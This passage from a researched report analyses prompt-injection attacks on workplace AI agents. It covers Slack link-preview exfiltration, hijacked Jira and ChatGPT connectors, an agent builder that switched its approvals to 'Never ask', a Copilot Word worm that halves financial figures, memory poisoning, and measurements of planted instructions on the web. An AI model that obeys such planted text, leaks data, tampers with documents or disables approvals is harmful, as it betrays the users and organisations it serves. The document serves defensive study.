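Johann Rehberger described this exfiltration route two years before SalesBleed used it in 2026, and Willison (2024) reported it at the time in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. Three months after Rehberger's warning, in November 2024, Anthropic introduced MCP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. Anthropic also published example servers, and the one for Slack left link previews on.

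The *Security Advisory* on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, explains why this could affect even a cautious company. Slack requests the linked address no matter how few people can read the channel. An administrator who limits the server to posting in one private channel might therefore wrongly assume that the agent can safely post without asking, since only a few colleagues can see the messages.

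In Rehberger's demonstration, Claude Desktop summarised a document and posted the summary to a private channel. Instructions in the document made it read the latest message in a different channel and add a link containing that message. When Slack built a preview of the link, it sent the message to Rehberger's server. In a second demonstration, invisible instructions in a source-code file made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leak an API key from a developer's settings file in the same way.

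Microsoft later made a similar assumption, that an agent could safely email its own user without approval. But opening such an email loaded outside images, which could carry data to an attacker (Willison, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*).

### A flaw that nobody will patch

Rehberger reported the Slack server's flaw on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the server two days later. It is unclear whether the report prompted this. Anthropic agreed to publication but did not plan to fix the flaw, although people were still downloading the server more than 14,000 times a week.

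VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* lists all default installations as affected and scores the flaw, CVE-2025-34072, at 9.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025) gives the same score, but Rehberger had scored it at 7.5. The higher score is based on the assumption that no user has to act. The lower score is easier to defend because in both demonstrations someone first asked the agent to read the attacker's file.

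Microsoft could repair EchoLeak on its own servers, but Anthropic's Slack server is a program that customers download and run themselves. Each customer has to find its own copies and change or remove them, and a developer may have installed one without telling the security team.

### Which agents and chat programs leaked

In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* invited readers to test their own agents. A test website recorded each preview request, including any data in the address, and visitors could then report which agent and chat program had produced it.

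Telegram with OpenClaw was one pair that leaked data. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can take actions unprompted. Telegram previewed OpenClaw's links by default. Apostol, in *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, adds Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio and Slack with certain bots, and names Discord among the affected platforms.

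OpenClaw on Telegram did not leak after its user switched previews off. Visitors to the website could also report other pairs of agent and app that produced no preview, but those reports are weaker evidence than the leaks. A request in the website's log proves that a preview happened, but a missing request might only mean that the agent failed to post a working link.

The participants were self-selected, so the results can't show how common the problem is. The results also cover only previews, and an attacker would still have to get planted instructions past the agent's other defences.

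### Who can switch previews off

In Slack, the program that posts a message can turn off previews for it with two settings, one for ordinary links and one for images and other media. The developer of the agent or connector therefore has to turn them off. Rehberger added both settings to Anthropic's server and found that the previews stopped. A company still running the server can make the same change in its own copy. With OpenClaw on Telegram, the person who runs the agent has to change a line in its configuration file.

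Apostol's article places most of the responsibility on the chat platforms. PromptArmor divides it more evenly, asking platforms to offer the setting and agent developers to use it or pass the choice on to users. This seems right, since Slack already offered the setting and Anthropic's server didn't use it. PromptArmor also wants platforms to let customers set previews separately for each channel, so a company could keep them in channels where only people post.

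With previews switched off, an employee who clicks the link will still send the data, as in the 2024 attack on Slack AI.

### A support ticket handled with an employee's rights

Some agents can send data back to an attacker without contacting an outside server. In May 2025 Atlassian launched an MCP server that lets outside AI programs work in Jira and Confluence. A month later, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of Cato Networks demonstrated an attack on it in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The attack went through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for handling support requests.

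The attacker submitted a ticket containing planted instructions. A support engineer then used Anthropic's Claude, connected through Atlassian's server, to process the ticket. Claude worked with the engineer's permissions, so it could read internal records that the attacker was not allowed to see. It followed the instructions and posted data from those records as a reply to the ticket, where the attacker could read it.

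The attacker had access only to a support portal, not to the MCP server, and Waizel and colleagues found many such portals with an ordinary web search. They did not report how often the attack succeeded. The data left through a normal function of the product, as in Miggo's calendar attack on Gemini, so blocking unknown websites would not have helped.

Willison, in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, pointed out that this one server contained the whole trifecta, because it could read private data, take in tickets from strangers and post replies that strangers could see. He did not know whether Atlassian had fixed anything and doubted that it could fix the problem fully. He recommended that a person confirm any reply an attacker might be able to read. Cato proposed a rule, which its own product can enforce, that blocks or flags an agent's attempts to create, add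 or edit anything. Blocking all such attempts would stop this attack, but it would also prevent the agent from answering tickets.

### AgentFlayer

Zenity presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on six products, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. The attacks on Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot largely repeated those Zenity had shown against Copilot a year earlier, but the attacks on the other four products show more clearly what connections add.

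The attack on ChatGPT passed through services run by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's connectors let ChatGPT search a user's Google Drive, among other places. Zenity Labs hid instructions in a document. When the user uploaded it and asked for a summary, ChatGPT instead searched the Drive for API keys and put them into an image address. OpenAI checked such addresses before loading them and rejected the researchers' first server, but it accepted images on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Any Azure customer can store an image and log the requests for it, so loading the image recorded the keys in the researchers' log.

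SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* says the attacker shares the file with the victim, which requires only an email address. That would make it much easier to target a particular person, but the technical report shows an upload. OpenAI paid a $1,111 reward and fixed the flaw, though *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary from the Zenity team, says "fixed" meant that the injection the team had used no longer worked. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports another attack through connectors, which the security company Radware found and OpenAI patched that December.

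For the Copilot Studio demonstration, Zenity Labs built a copy of a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had developed and Microsoft had promoted in a video. Zenity Labs connected the copy to Salesforce and let any incoming email start it. One email made the agent look up customer records and send dozens of them to the attacker. Because the attack targeted only the copy, it did not expose any real McKinsey or client data.

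Microsoft received the report on 21 February 2025, rated the flaw critical and issued a fix on 24 April. Zenity's tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly trained or adjusted its filters to catch the reported text, and the researchers warned that other wordings would work. Capsule's ShareLeak attack on a Copilot Studio agent, reported that November, supports the warning.

Salesforce's Einstein assistant had an unusual safeguard. The model chose which records to fetch, but ordinary code displayed them without passing them to the model first. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* reports that the records stayed in the conversation, so the model read them when an employee asked a follow-up question. The researchers submitted four support cases through a public form, splitting their instructions to the model across the subject lines. When an employee asked for the open cases and then about the first one,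 Einstein replaced the email addresses of the company's customers with the attacker's. The attack worked only if the company had added a tool for updating contacts, which Einstein did not have by default.

Salesforce first closed the report, saying its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on it, but it would not give a date. It later told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the specific issue on 11 July 2025. *Prompt Mines* states that the attack still worked, although Zenity may have written that before the fix. SecurityWeek also reports Zenity's statement that vendors had marked everything except the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio flaws as "won't fix". That doesn't match Salesforce's first reply, which promised a fix without a deadline.

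The longest attack path led to Cursor, an AI code editor. Many companies use Zendesk for customer support and automatically copy its tickets into Jira, so an outsider could create a Jira ticket without an account by emailing the support address. Zenity Labs planted instructions in such a ticket and asked Cursor, which was connected to Jira through MCP, to handle it. Cursor refused when the ticket openly asked for API keys, but complied when the ticket described them in other words. It could send the keys out in a web request or post them in a ticket comment, and Zendesk might then pass that comment back to the email's sender.

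The attack needed Cursor's auto-run mode, which lets the agent use its tools without asking each time. In a second test, Cursor found dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer, even though the researcher had turned on a setting meant to protect outside files. Auto-run was off for that test, so Cursor stopped before sending the credentials.

Cursor replied on 30 June 2025 that this was "a known issue" and that users should review each MCP server and connect only those with trusted content. But the developer in this case had connected a legitimate server, the company's own Jira. The danger came from a connection to Zendesk that somebody else may have set up years before.

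### One link that built an agent

In July 2026, Zenity Labs described an attack called AgentForger on ChatGPT's workspace agents. Employees create these agents by describing them in a chat, and the agents can work in Outlook, Gmail, Slack, Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams. The page for building agents ran instructions contained in its web address as soon as the page opened. Varonis had found the same weakness in Copilot and Rovo.

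AgentForger used this weakness to create a new agent. In Zenity's test, the builder attached the accounts the employee had already connected, changed Outlook's approval setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask", and launched the agent. The agent then checked the mailbox about every five minutes for instructions from the attacker and emailed back the results. The preview mode also ran the agent on the real accounts, though a user might take it for a rehearsal.

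The employee had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to workspace agents and have connected at least one account. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* notes that no new consent screen appeared because the account was already connected. Google or Microsoft had asked the employee once whether ChatGPT could use the account, and the employee's consent also covered an agent they had never seen.

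OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June, four days after Zenity reported it. Zenity had said the flaw arose because the link ran by itself and because the same text that gave the agent its tasks could switch off its approvals. Fixing the link is enough to stop this attack, but an approval setting gives little protection if other planted text can reach the builder and change that setting.

### Who is responsible for a flaw in a combination?

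| Attack | Data in reach | How the instructions got in | How the data got out | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack MCP server | Slack messages and whatever else the agent could read | Document or source-code file | Slack's link preview | Anthropic archived the server without a fix |
| Atlassian MCP server | Internal support records | Support ticket | Reply in the same ticket | No confirmed fix |
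| ChatGPT connectors | Files in Google Drive | Uploaded document | Image stored on Azure | OpenAI stopped the reported injection |
| Cursor with Jira | Developer's files | Email that became a Zendesk and then a Jira ticket | Web request or ticket comment | Cursor told users to review their servers |
| AgentForger | Accounts connected to ChatGPT | Prompt inside a link | Email from the new agent | OpenAI fixed it in four days |

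OpenAI could fix AgentForger quickly because the flaw was in its own page. It is harder to decide who is responsible when an attack passes through several companies' products. Cursor left the choice of servers to its users. Atlassian likewise calls connecting an MCP client "a customer-elected action" and suggests that customers limit the agent's access, review its actions and keep logs. Waizel and colleagues say the risk they demonstrated "is not about a specific vendor".

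The vendors have a point, because only the customer can find out everything it has connected. Zendesk can't tell that a developer's code editor will eventually read a complaint, nor can Cursor tell that a Jira ticket began as a stranger's email. But often no one at the customer's company knows about every connection either. The person who linked Zendesk to Jira and the developer who installed Cursor each made a reasonable choice, but they may never have spoken.

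A vendor can make its own product safer without knowing what customers will connect to it. Anthropic could have turned off previews in its Slack server, and Atlassian could require confirmation before an agent posts where outsiders can read. It seems fair to hold vendors responsible for defaults like these, and customers for the connections they add.

This division still leaves gaps. The record for CVE-2025-34072 could name Anthropic's server because two missing settings explained the leak, but no single missing setting explains the attack path from Zendesk through Jira to Cursor. *Pwn the Enterprise* lists the report of that attack as "ticket closed".

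## Can a hijacked assistant change documents, keep instructions or spread them?

Most of the attacks so far stole data, so vendors could often stop them by blocking the route the data took out. Other attacks can do harm without sending data anywhere. In researchers' tests, Gemini deleted calendar events and opened windows. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes an attack that matters more to an office, in which Copilot in Word changed the figures in a report and copied the attacker's instructions into it, so the report could carry the attack on to the next document. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, published the attack on 28 July 2026, while it still worked.

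### How one Word document infects another

The attacker writes the instructions in white, eight-point letters on a white page, much as in the PDF used against Notion. Copilot removes colour and font size before it passes the text to the model, so the model receives the instructions as ordinary text.

Smith, in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, stresses that Måløy did not show anything happening when someone only opens or shares the file. The instructions take effect once the file enters Copilot's context, usually because an employee attaches it. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026) explains that Copilot may also pick the attacker's file itself, because in a mode called Work IQ it searches the employee's OneDrive for relevant material.

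Måløy's instructions told Copilot to halve every financial figure in the document it was drafting. They also told it to copy the instructions themselves into that document and hide them there, which they presented as source tracking and formatting. Copilot did both without telling the user. An assistant can't simply refuse to copy passages between documents, because a company might well want it to carry over a confidentiality notice.

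### Two colleagues and a financial report

In Måløy's example, an employee preparing a financial report downloads a market analysis from a website she trusts, unaware that an attacker has compromised it. She gives the analysis to Copilot as source material. Copilot alters the company's own figures in the report and adds the attacker's instructions. She saves and shares the report. When a colleague later uses it as a source for another report, the instructions take effect again.

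Suppose the company's true revenue was €8 million, but the first report gives it as €4 million. If the colleague's Copilot halves that figure again, the second report will give €2 million. Someone who checks the second report against the first will notice the difference and correct the figure to €4 million, which is still wrong. They would find the original error only by checking the company's accounts.

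Deleting the market analysis would not help by then, because both reports carry the instructions. Måløy found that the chain kept working without the original file, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. The colleague also has less reason to be suspicious than the first employee did, because the instructions now come from a coworker's report. A rule that treats only outside files as untrusted would miss that report.

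The attack sends nothing to the attacker, so restricting images, links and web requests would not stop it. The attacker may never learn whether it worked. It would therefore be of little use for stealing secrets but might be very useful for sabotage.

### Two fixes that did not close the method

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, with videos and the exact prompts, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. On 3 April, Microsoft released a redesigned feature called "Edit with Copilot". Måløy found on 9 April that the feature stopped his original wording, but he got the attack to work again the same day by telling Copilot to manipulate financial figures instead.

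Microsoft's second fix, on 14 July, upgraded the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A day later, Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, with the newer GPT-5.6. The upgrade may have made the attack less reliable, since one success doesn't show how often it works, but customers can't assume that the next model will stop it.

Måløy had planned to wait 90 days before publishing but waited 144. He wrote that the attack still worked with all of Microsoft's current mitigations in place. In a statement reprinted by TechRadar, Microsoft said it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". Both statements can be true because, according to Smith, the fixes blocked Måløy's original prompts but not modified ones. Neither Microsoft nor Måløy appears to have announced a fix for the broader method since then.

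Måløy explained how the attack works but withheld the wording of his prompts. He reasoned that organisations can't protect themselves against a risk they don't know about, and that staying silent wouldn't make them safer. This compromise seems fair, although withholding the prompts probably doesn't delay a skilled attacker for long. It also prevents other researchers from repeating his exact test, so Microsoft's confirmation in March is the best outside evidence for the attack.

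He thinks the method is hard to stop because a model must read a text to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text has already influenced the model. According to iTnews, he also says a separate detector would need to be roughly as capable as the model it protects.

That argument is strong for visible instructions but weaker for white text on a white page. Ordinary code can compare the text colour with the background and leave out whatever a reader couldn't see. An attacker could respond by putting visible instructions in a long appendix, but an employee might then find them. Smith points out that Word's own Document Inspector, a tool for finding hidden content, does not detect white text on white. Måløy also suggests that generated documents should record their sources and the model's edits. This wouldn't prevent an infection, but it would help a company find every report derived from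 the market analysis.

### Morris II, a self-copying email

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues built a mock mail assistant that forwarded planted instructions to a user's contacts. Morris II, a research project published in March 2024 and named after a 1988 internet worm, further developed the idea of a prompt that copies itself.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that spread between AI email assistants. An email with planted instructions arrived in a mailbox whose assistant used stored mail to write its answers. When the assistant retrieved that email, the instructions used role-play to get the model past its restrictions. The model then copied them into outgoing mail, which carried them to the next mailbox. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* says the prompt could also extract names, phone numbers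 and card details, and send spam. The researchers tested the worm only in a controlled environment, not on a publicly available email assistant.

Måløy's attack worked in Microsoft Copilot, a commercial product. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, puts Copilot's paid seats at 30 million. The attack spread without the assistant sending anything, because employees share reports anyway. Willison (2026) described it as an upgrade from ordinary prompt injection to "full self-replicating worms".

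The Word attack is not quite a worm in the usual sense, since a conventional worm can spread between computers without anyone's help. This attack spreads only when someone asks Copilot for a new document and an infected one is among the sources. How far it would spread in a real company therefore depends on how often employees reuse one another's reports and how often Copilot follows the injected instructions.

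### Memory poisoning

Instructions in an assistant's memory can take effect much more often than instructions in a document, which do nothing until Copilot reads that document again. Microsoft (2026) explains that assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT can remember a user's preferences, details of past projects and standing rules, such as a request to answer formally, across conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false facts or instructions into this memory, and the assistant uses them in later conversations.

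A stored memory can influence every conversation, whereas Copilot retrieved EchoLeak's email only when it matched an employee's question. Microsoft (2026) warned in June that memory lets an attacker prepare an attack in one session and carry it out in another. By then, defences are often weaker and investigators find it harder to trace the cause.

In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Johann Rehberger showed how an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product companies use, store an instruction. A user uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein with instructions in the middle and asked for a summary. Copilot ended its answer by asking whether the information had been helpful. Either reply, "yes" or "no", triggered Copilot to store the attacker's instruction. Rehberger had used the same kind of delayed trigger against Gemini.

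The biography was no longer needed. Whenever the user later gave Copilot a password or code, even in a new conversation, Copilot displayed a small web page that used a font from Rehberger's server. The browser's request for the font contained the secret. Microsoft's content security policy restricted fonts less tightly than images.

Microsoft reported the memory flaw fixed in December 2025 and closed the font route on 5 March 2026, under the identifier CVE-2026-24299. Blocking new planted memories does not by itself remove existing ones, so affected users would still have had to delete them.

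An administrator would have had trouble finding out who was affected. Microsoft turned memory on by default for companies, and according to its April 2026 documentation, memory actions left no entries in the audit log. The user's only clue was a small "Memory updated" note below the prompt. Rehberger recommends that an assistant save a memory automatically only when the user clearly asked for it, and otherwise suggest it first. In the Einstein case, the user would then have seen a strange rule about passwords and could have declined it.

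### CoSnitch: from a web page into memory

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The first made Copilot run a prompt as soon as someone opened a link, as in SearchLeak. The second let that prompt collect data from connected accounts, such as Gmail, and send it out by having Copilot open a web address. The third let a web page write to Copilot's memory.

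To test the memory flaw, Varonis put hidden instructions in a web page and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot returned a normal summary but also stored the instructions. In one example, the instructions planted a memory that a known security flaw posed no risk. A user who later asked Copilot about that flaw might have left it unfixed, even though the attacker had never touched the user's computer.

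People usually respond to a hijacked account by changing the password and logging out every device. Neither step removes a planted memory, and Varonis found that re-enrolling the device didn't either. Varonis writes that the memory persists "forever", but it also says that users can delete it in Copilot's settings, which is simple if they think to look there.

Varonis discovered the link flaw partly by questioning Copilot. The researchers kept asking about its explanations of why a link could not run a prompt by itself, until one answer included an undocumented setting. They then built a link with that setting, and it ran a prompt by itself.

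The flaws share the identifier CVE-2026-24301, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives their severity score as 8.8. Varonis reported them in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them on its servers on 18 August 2026. Varonis had seen no sign that anyone had exploited them, though Microsoft had already caught companies trying to plant recommendations for their own products in assistants' memories.

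Varonis tested a consumer product, although it emphasises the danger to businesses. A flaw that Måløy disclosed in June 2026 applies more directly to offices. iTnews reports that a malicious web page could make the "Summarise with Copilot" feature save a memory that carried over between the user's web and work sessions. Microsoft fixed the flaw for every customer.

### The promptware kill chain

In security, a "kill chain" is a model that divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues proposed one for prompt injection in January 2026. They argue that these attacks have come to resemble malware, and call the prompts "promptware". They classified 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Their classifications add up to the following totals.

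| Stage | What happens | Incidents (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted instructions enter the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The instructions get the model past its restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The instructions make the model find out which data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond a single answer | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the assistant new instructions | 2 |
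| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attack does its intended damage | 36 |

At least 21 incidents reached four or more stages according to the paper's abstract, but at least 15 according to its introduction. The paper's classifications support the higher figure, and no incident reached more than five stages. The paper describes steady growth, from two or three stages in 2023 to five in some recent attacks. But it lists only three incidents from 2023, and most of its 36 incidents are researchers' demonstrations. The growth may partly reflect what researchers chose to try.

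The paper classifies some incidents generously. It counts EchoLeak as persistent because the email stayed in the mailbox, as any email does until someone deletes it. It also counts EchoLeak as privilege escalation because Copilot automatically mixed retrieved text into its context, although the paper defines that stage as getting a model to bypass its safety limits. If messages and files that only wait for retrieval did not count as persistent, five incidents, including EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and GeminiJack, would fall below four stages.

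The paper also undercounts, finding no lateral movement in 2023 although Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it that year. The stages are useful for describing an attack, but the number of stages is a poor measure of its danger.

### How far the comparison with malware holds

The comparison works well for the Word attack, which Måløy published six months after the paper. As with a computer virus, a company would have to find every infected copy, because removing the first one doesn't stop the others. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, published on Schneier on Security, the website of one of the paper's authors, also uses the virus comparison for an email assistant that forwards planted instructions to all its user's contacts.

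Attackers can also control a hijacked assistant remotely. In an October 2024 demonstration, planted memories made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new commands from a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could change the commands at any time without reaching the victim again. The agent in Zenity's AgentForger attack later checked a mailbox for commands in much the same way.

A model may ignore planted text, whereas a computer executes malicious code as written. A poisoned memory therefore ensures only that the text returns to the model's context. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that models respond unpredictably, yet they write that a poisoned memory "guarantees" that the attack will start again.

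Antivirus software is also poorly suited to this problem. Smith points out that a clean scan doesn't show that every sentence in a document is safe for an assistant to read. A scanner could look for the wording of a known attack, but Måløy got past Microsoft's first fix just by changing the prompt.

In one respect, planted text is easier to contain than a conventional worm, which can survive for years on computers that nobody updates. The text can't do anything without an assistant, and it can use only the assistant's tools. Microsoft could interrupt the Word attack for all customers at once with a server-side fix, even if the model still followed the planted instructions. For example, ordinary code could remove invisible text from each document before Copilot saves it. The figures in the first report would still be wrong, but the report would no longer carry hidden instructions to the colleague.

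## Has anyone used these attacks against real organisations?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, mostly on their own accounts and test data. A demonstration shows that an attack was possible at the time of the test. Planted instructions found on a public website or in real email show that somebody tried an attack, but not that any assistant followed them. Proving harm requires an investigated case with an identified victim.

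As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone stealing a named organisation's data by hijacking the assistant in its mail, chat, document or customer-record platform. There are dozens of demonstrations of attacks on these platforms, and some real emails have contained planted instructions, most of which were advertising.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

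The open web is the easiest place to look for planted instructions. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published in April 2026, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and then reviewed the matches, since many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. In total, they confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 2,042 hosts.

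That total is a poor measure of how common the practice is, because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan specifically for the phrases. Common Crawl is a better guide. They found planted instructions on 285 hosts there, or about one in 87,000. Half of the 2,042 hosts carried the same instruction, to repeat a fixed text forever, so a single operator or piece of software may be responsible for that half.

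| Aim of the instruction | Number found (some had several aims) |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Extract hidden data | 13 |

Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine targeted the developer's hidden instructions and four targeted other secrets. Site owners had put 78% of all the instructions on their own sites, often to annoy or turn away programs that copy web pages. Those cases differ greatly from an attack in which a stranger sends text to a company's mailbox. The instructions most similar to the workplace attacks were 48 that promoted a job candidate, much like the CV in David C's example.

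Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 different instructions, in four formats, and asked for summaries. When the pages were reduced to plain text, the models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs overall, and small models did so in 8%. The overall rate fell to 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML code, which can reveal that a passage is hidden. Part of that drop came from the fifth of HTML runs that failed, mainly because the pages were too long. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

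The plain-text result matters for office software because some office programs also remove formatting, as Copilot in Word did in Måløy's attack. But the rates come from crude instructions that nobody had adapted to a particular model, and the models had no tools to misuse. A patient attacker would probably succeed more often.

### What Google's 32% rise counted

Google published a similar study, *AI threats in the wild*, on 23 April 2026. It scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Software first searched for common injection phrases, Gemini then classified the intent of each passage, and people reviewed the results. Detections in the "malicious" category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

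This category covered attempts to steal data or to destroy files on the user's machine. Google separately counted pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to deter AI agents. The post gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google described the number of data-theft attempts as small, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as copies of the data-theft prompts researchers published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that in the same week the security company Forcepoint published its own findings of instructions planted on the web.

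Neither Common Crawl study covered companies' mailboxes, chats or customer databases, because the archive leaves out pages that require a login. Both studies also began by searching for known phrases. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's filter because it avoided such phrases, so these searches could have missed the same text even on a public page. The studies are good evidence that sophisticated data theft was rare on the open web, but weak evidence about office platforms.

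### Companies that advertise to an assistant's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its researchers had reviewed links to AI services in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a favourable memory in the reader's assistant.

The companies put the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already in the web address, the same route SearchLeak used. The prompt asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. Some prompts contained paragraphs of marketing copy. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Free tools generate these buttons, and their makers promote them as a way to appear more often in AI answers.

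This is the clearest published evidence of real use against people who might be at work. The senders were genuine businesses trying to influence people's assistants without telling the users. But Microsoft counted only attempts, and did not measure how many altered an assistant's memory. It wrote that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on an assistant's poisoned advice is hypothetical.

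Microsoft also wrote that every case involved legitimate businesses and none involved criminals. This offers limited reassurance, because the 50 prompts were promotional by definition and would not have included a data-stealing link like SearchLeak's.

### Headlines that sound like real attacks

News coverage can make researchers' demonstrations look like real attacks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, called ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", although the hackers were Cato's researchers. Okemwa (2026) used the headline *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, although the article's summary correctly described the work as that of security researchers.

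Other reports describe real break-ins that involved AI but not prompt injection. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) is about an attacker who instructed their own AI agents and used them as hacking tools, whereas prompt injection takes over somebody else's agents.

According to an October report, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), AI agents reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software of the kind that companies connect to their own. This alone doesn't show that planted instructions hijacked an assistant, because agents can also break into a system through a stolen password or an ordinary software flaw. If an investigation established that planted instructions did hijack one, this would be the missing case of prompt injection against a named organisation.

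### Where "no known exploitation" comes from

Reports on these flaws usually say that nobody is known to have exploited them. That statement nearly always comes from the product's maker or the company that found the flaw. Microsoft made it about EchoLeak, according to SiliconANGLE, and Cato made it about ReLeak, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

Official records add only limited evidence, although they look more independent. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attaches a short assessment to many CVE records, including a field for exploitation. In GCVE (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws, that field is "none" for EchoLeak. CISA recorded this on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public, and the assessment still had the same date when the record was updated in November 2026. It therefore reflects what CISA knew in the first days and can't rule out that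 exploitation was discovered later.

For another Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-59252, STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's label, "Not Exploited", and GCVE (2025) gives CISA's assessment, again "none", made nine days after publication. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59272* shows that CISA entered "none" for a third Copilot flaw within the same minute, which suggests that CISA processed the entries routinely and did not investigate each flaw separately.

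ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* says there were no reports of anyone exploiting SearchLeak, but it names The Hacker News as its source. When a vendor, a news site and a government agency all give the same reassurance, it may come from a single original statement.

CISA (2026) also keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It adds an entry only on "evidence of active exploitation", a much stricter test than a high severity score. The catalogue is most useful for deciding which repairs to install first, but Microsoft repairs Copilot flaws itself. A missing entry would therefore be weaker evidence against exploitation for a Copilot flaw than for one in Windows.

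The statements may still be true, but customers cannot judge a denial from Microsoft without knowing which of its server records it searched and how far back those records went.

### What logs would and would not show

A company that suspected a theft could start by searching its email for the planted message, which may still be there. But if the message reads like ordinary office mail, an investigator would have to know what to look for.

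Network traffic records often help less, because the stolen data tends to leave through a service the company already trusts. Web traffic is encrypted, so unless the company decrypts it for inspection, its network log usually shows only the domain an employee's browser contacted and not the rest of the address, which contains the stolen text.

| How the data left | What contacted the attacker's server | What the customer's own records could show |
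|---|---|---|
| Image address passed on by Teams or Bing | Microsoft's servers | A browser's request to a Microsoft domain |
| Link in a document saved by Copilot | Microsoft's servers | An unfamiliar file in the employee's storage |
| Link preview in Slack | Slack's servers | The message containing the link |
| Domain-name lookup | A DNS resolver | A long, strange domain name, if the company logs lookups |
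| Reply to a support ticket | Nothing | The reply itself |

ThaiCERT advised administrators to look for Copilot search links with unusual or encoded text and for abnormal connections to Bing's image service. The links are the better clue, because Copilot's page was allowed to load images from Bing and a single extra request would not stand out.

The assistant's own log would be more useful if it recorded which documents the assistant retrieved for each answer, which tools it used and what it wrote. In Ruth's case, such a log would show that the assistant opened three rival quotes after a question about brake cables, which looks odd. But if Ruth had asked it to compare the suppliers' prices, opening those quotes would be normal, and only the image address in the answer would reveal the theft. The chat window can't replace a log, because after PromptArmor's attack Rovo's chat window showed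 only the suggested ticket updates.

Microsoft published searches that customers can run in Defender, its security product, to look for attempts to plant promotional memories. They find emails and Teams messages with links that open an assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". If the customer uses Microsoft's link-checking service, another search shows who clicked. A click doesn't prove that the assistant stored anything, so somebody has to check its memory settings.

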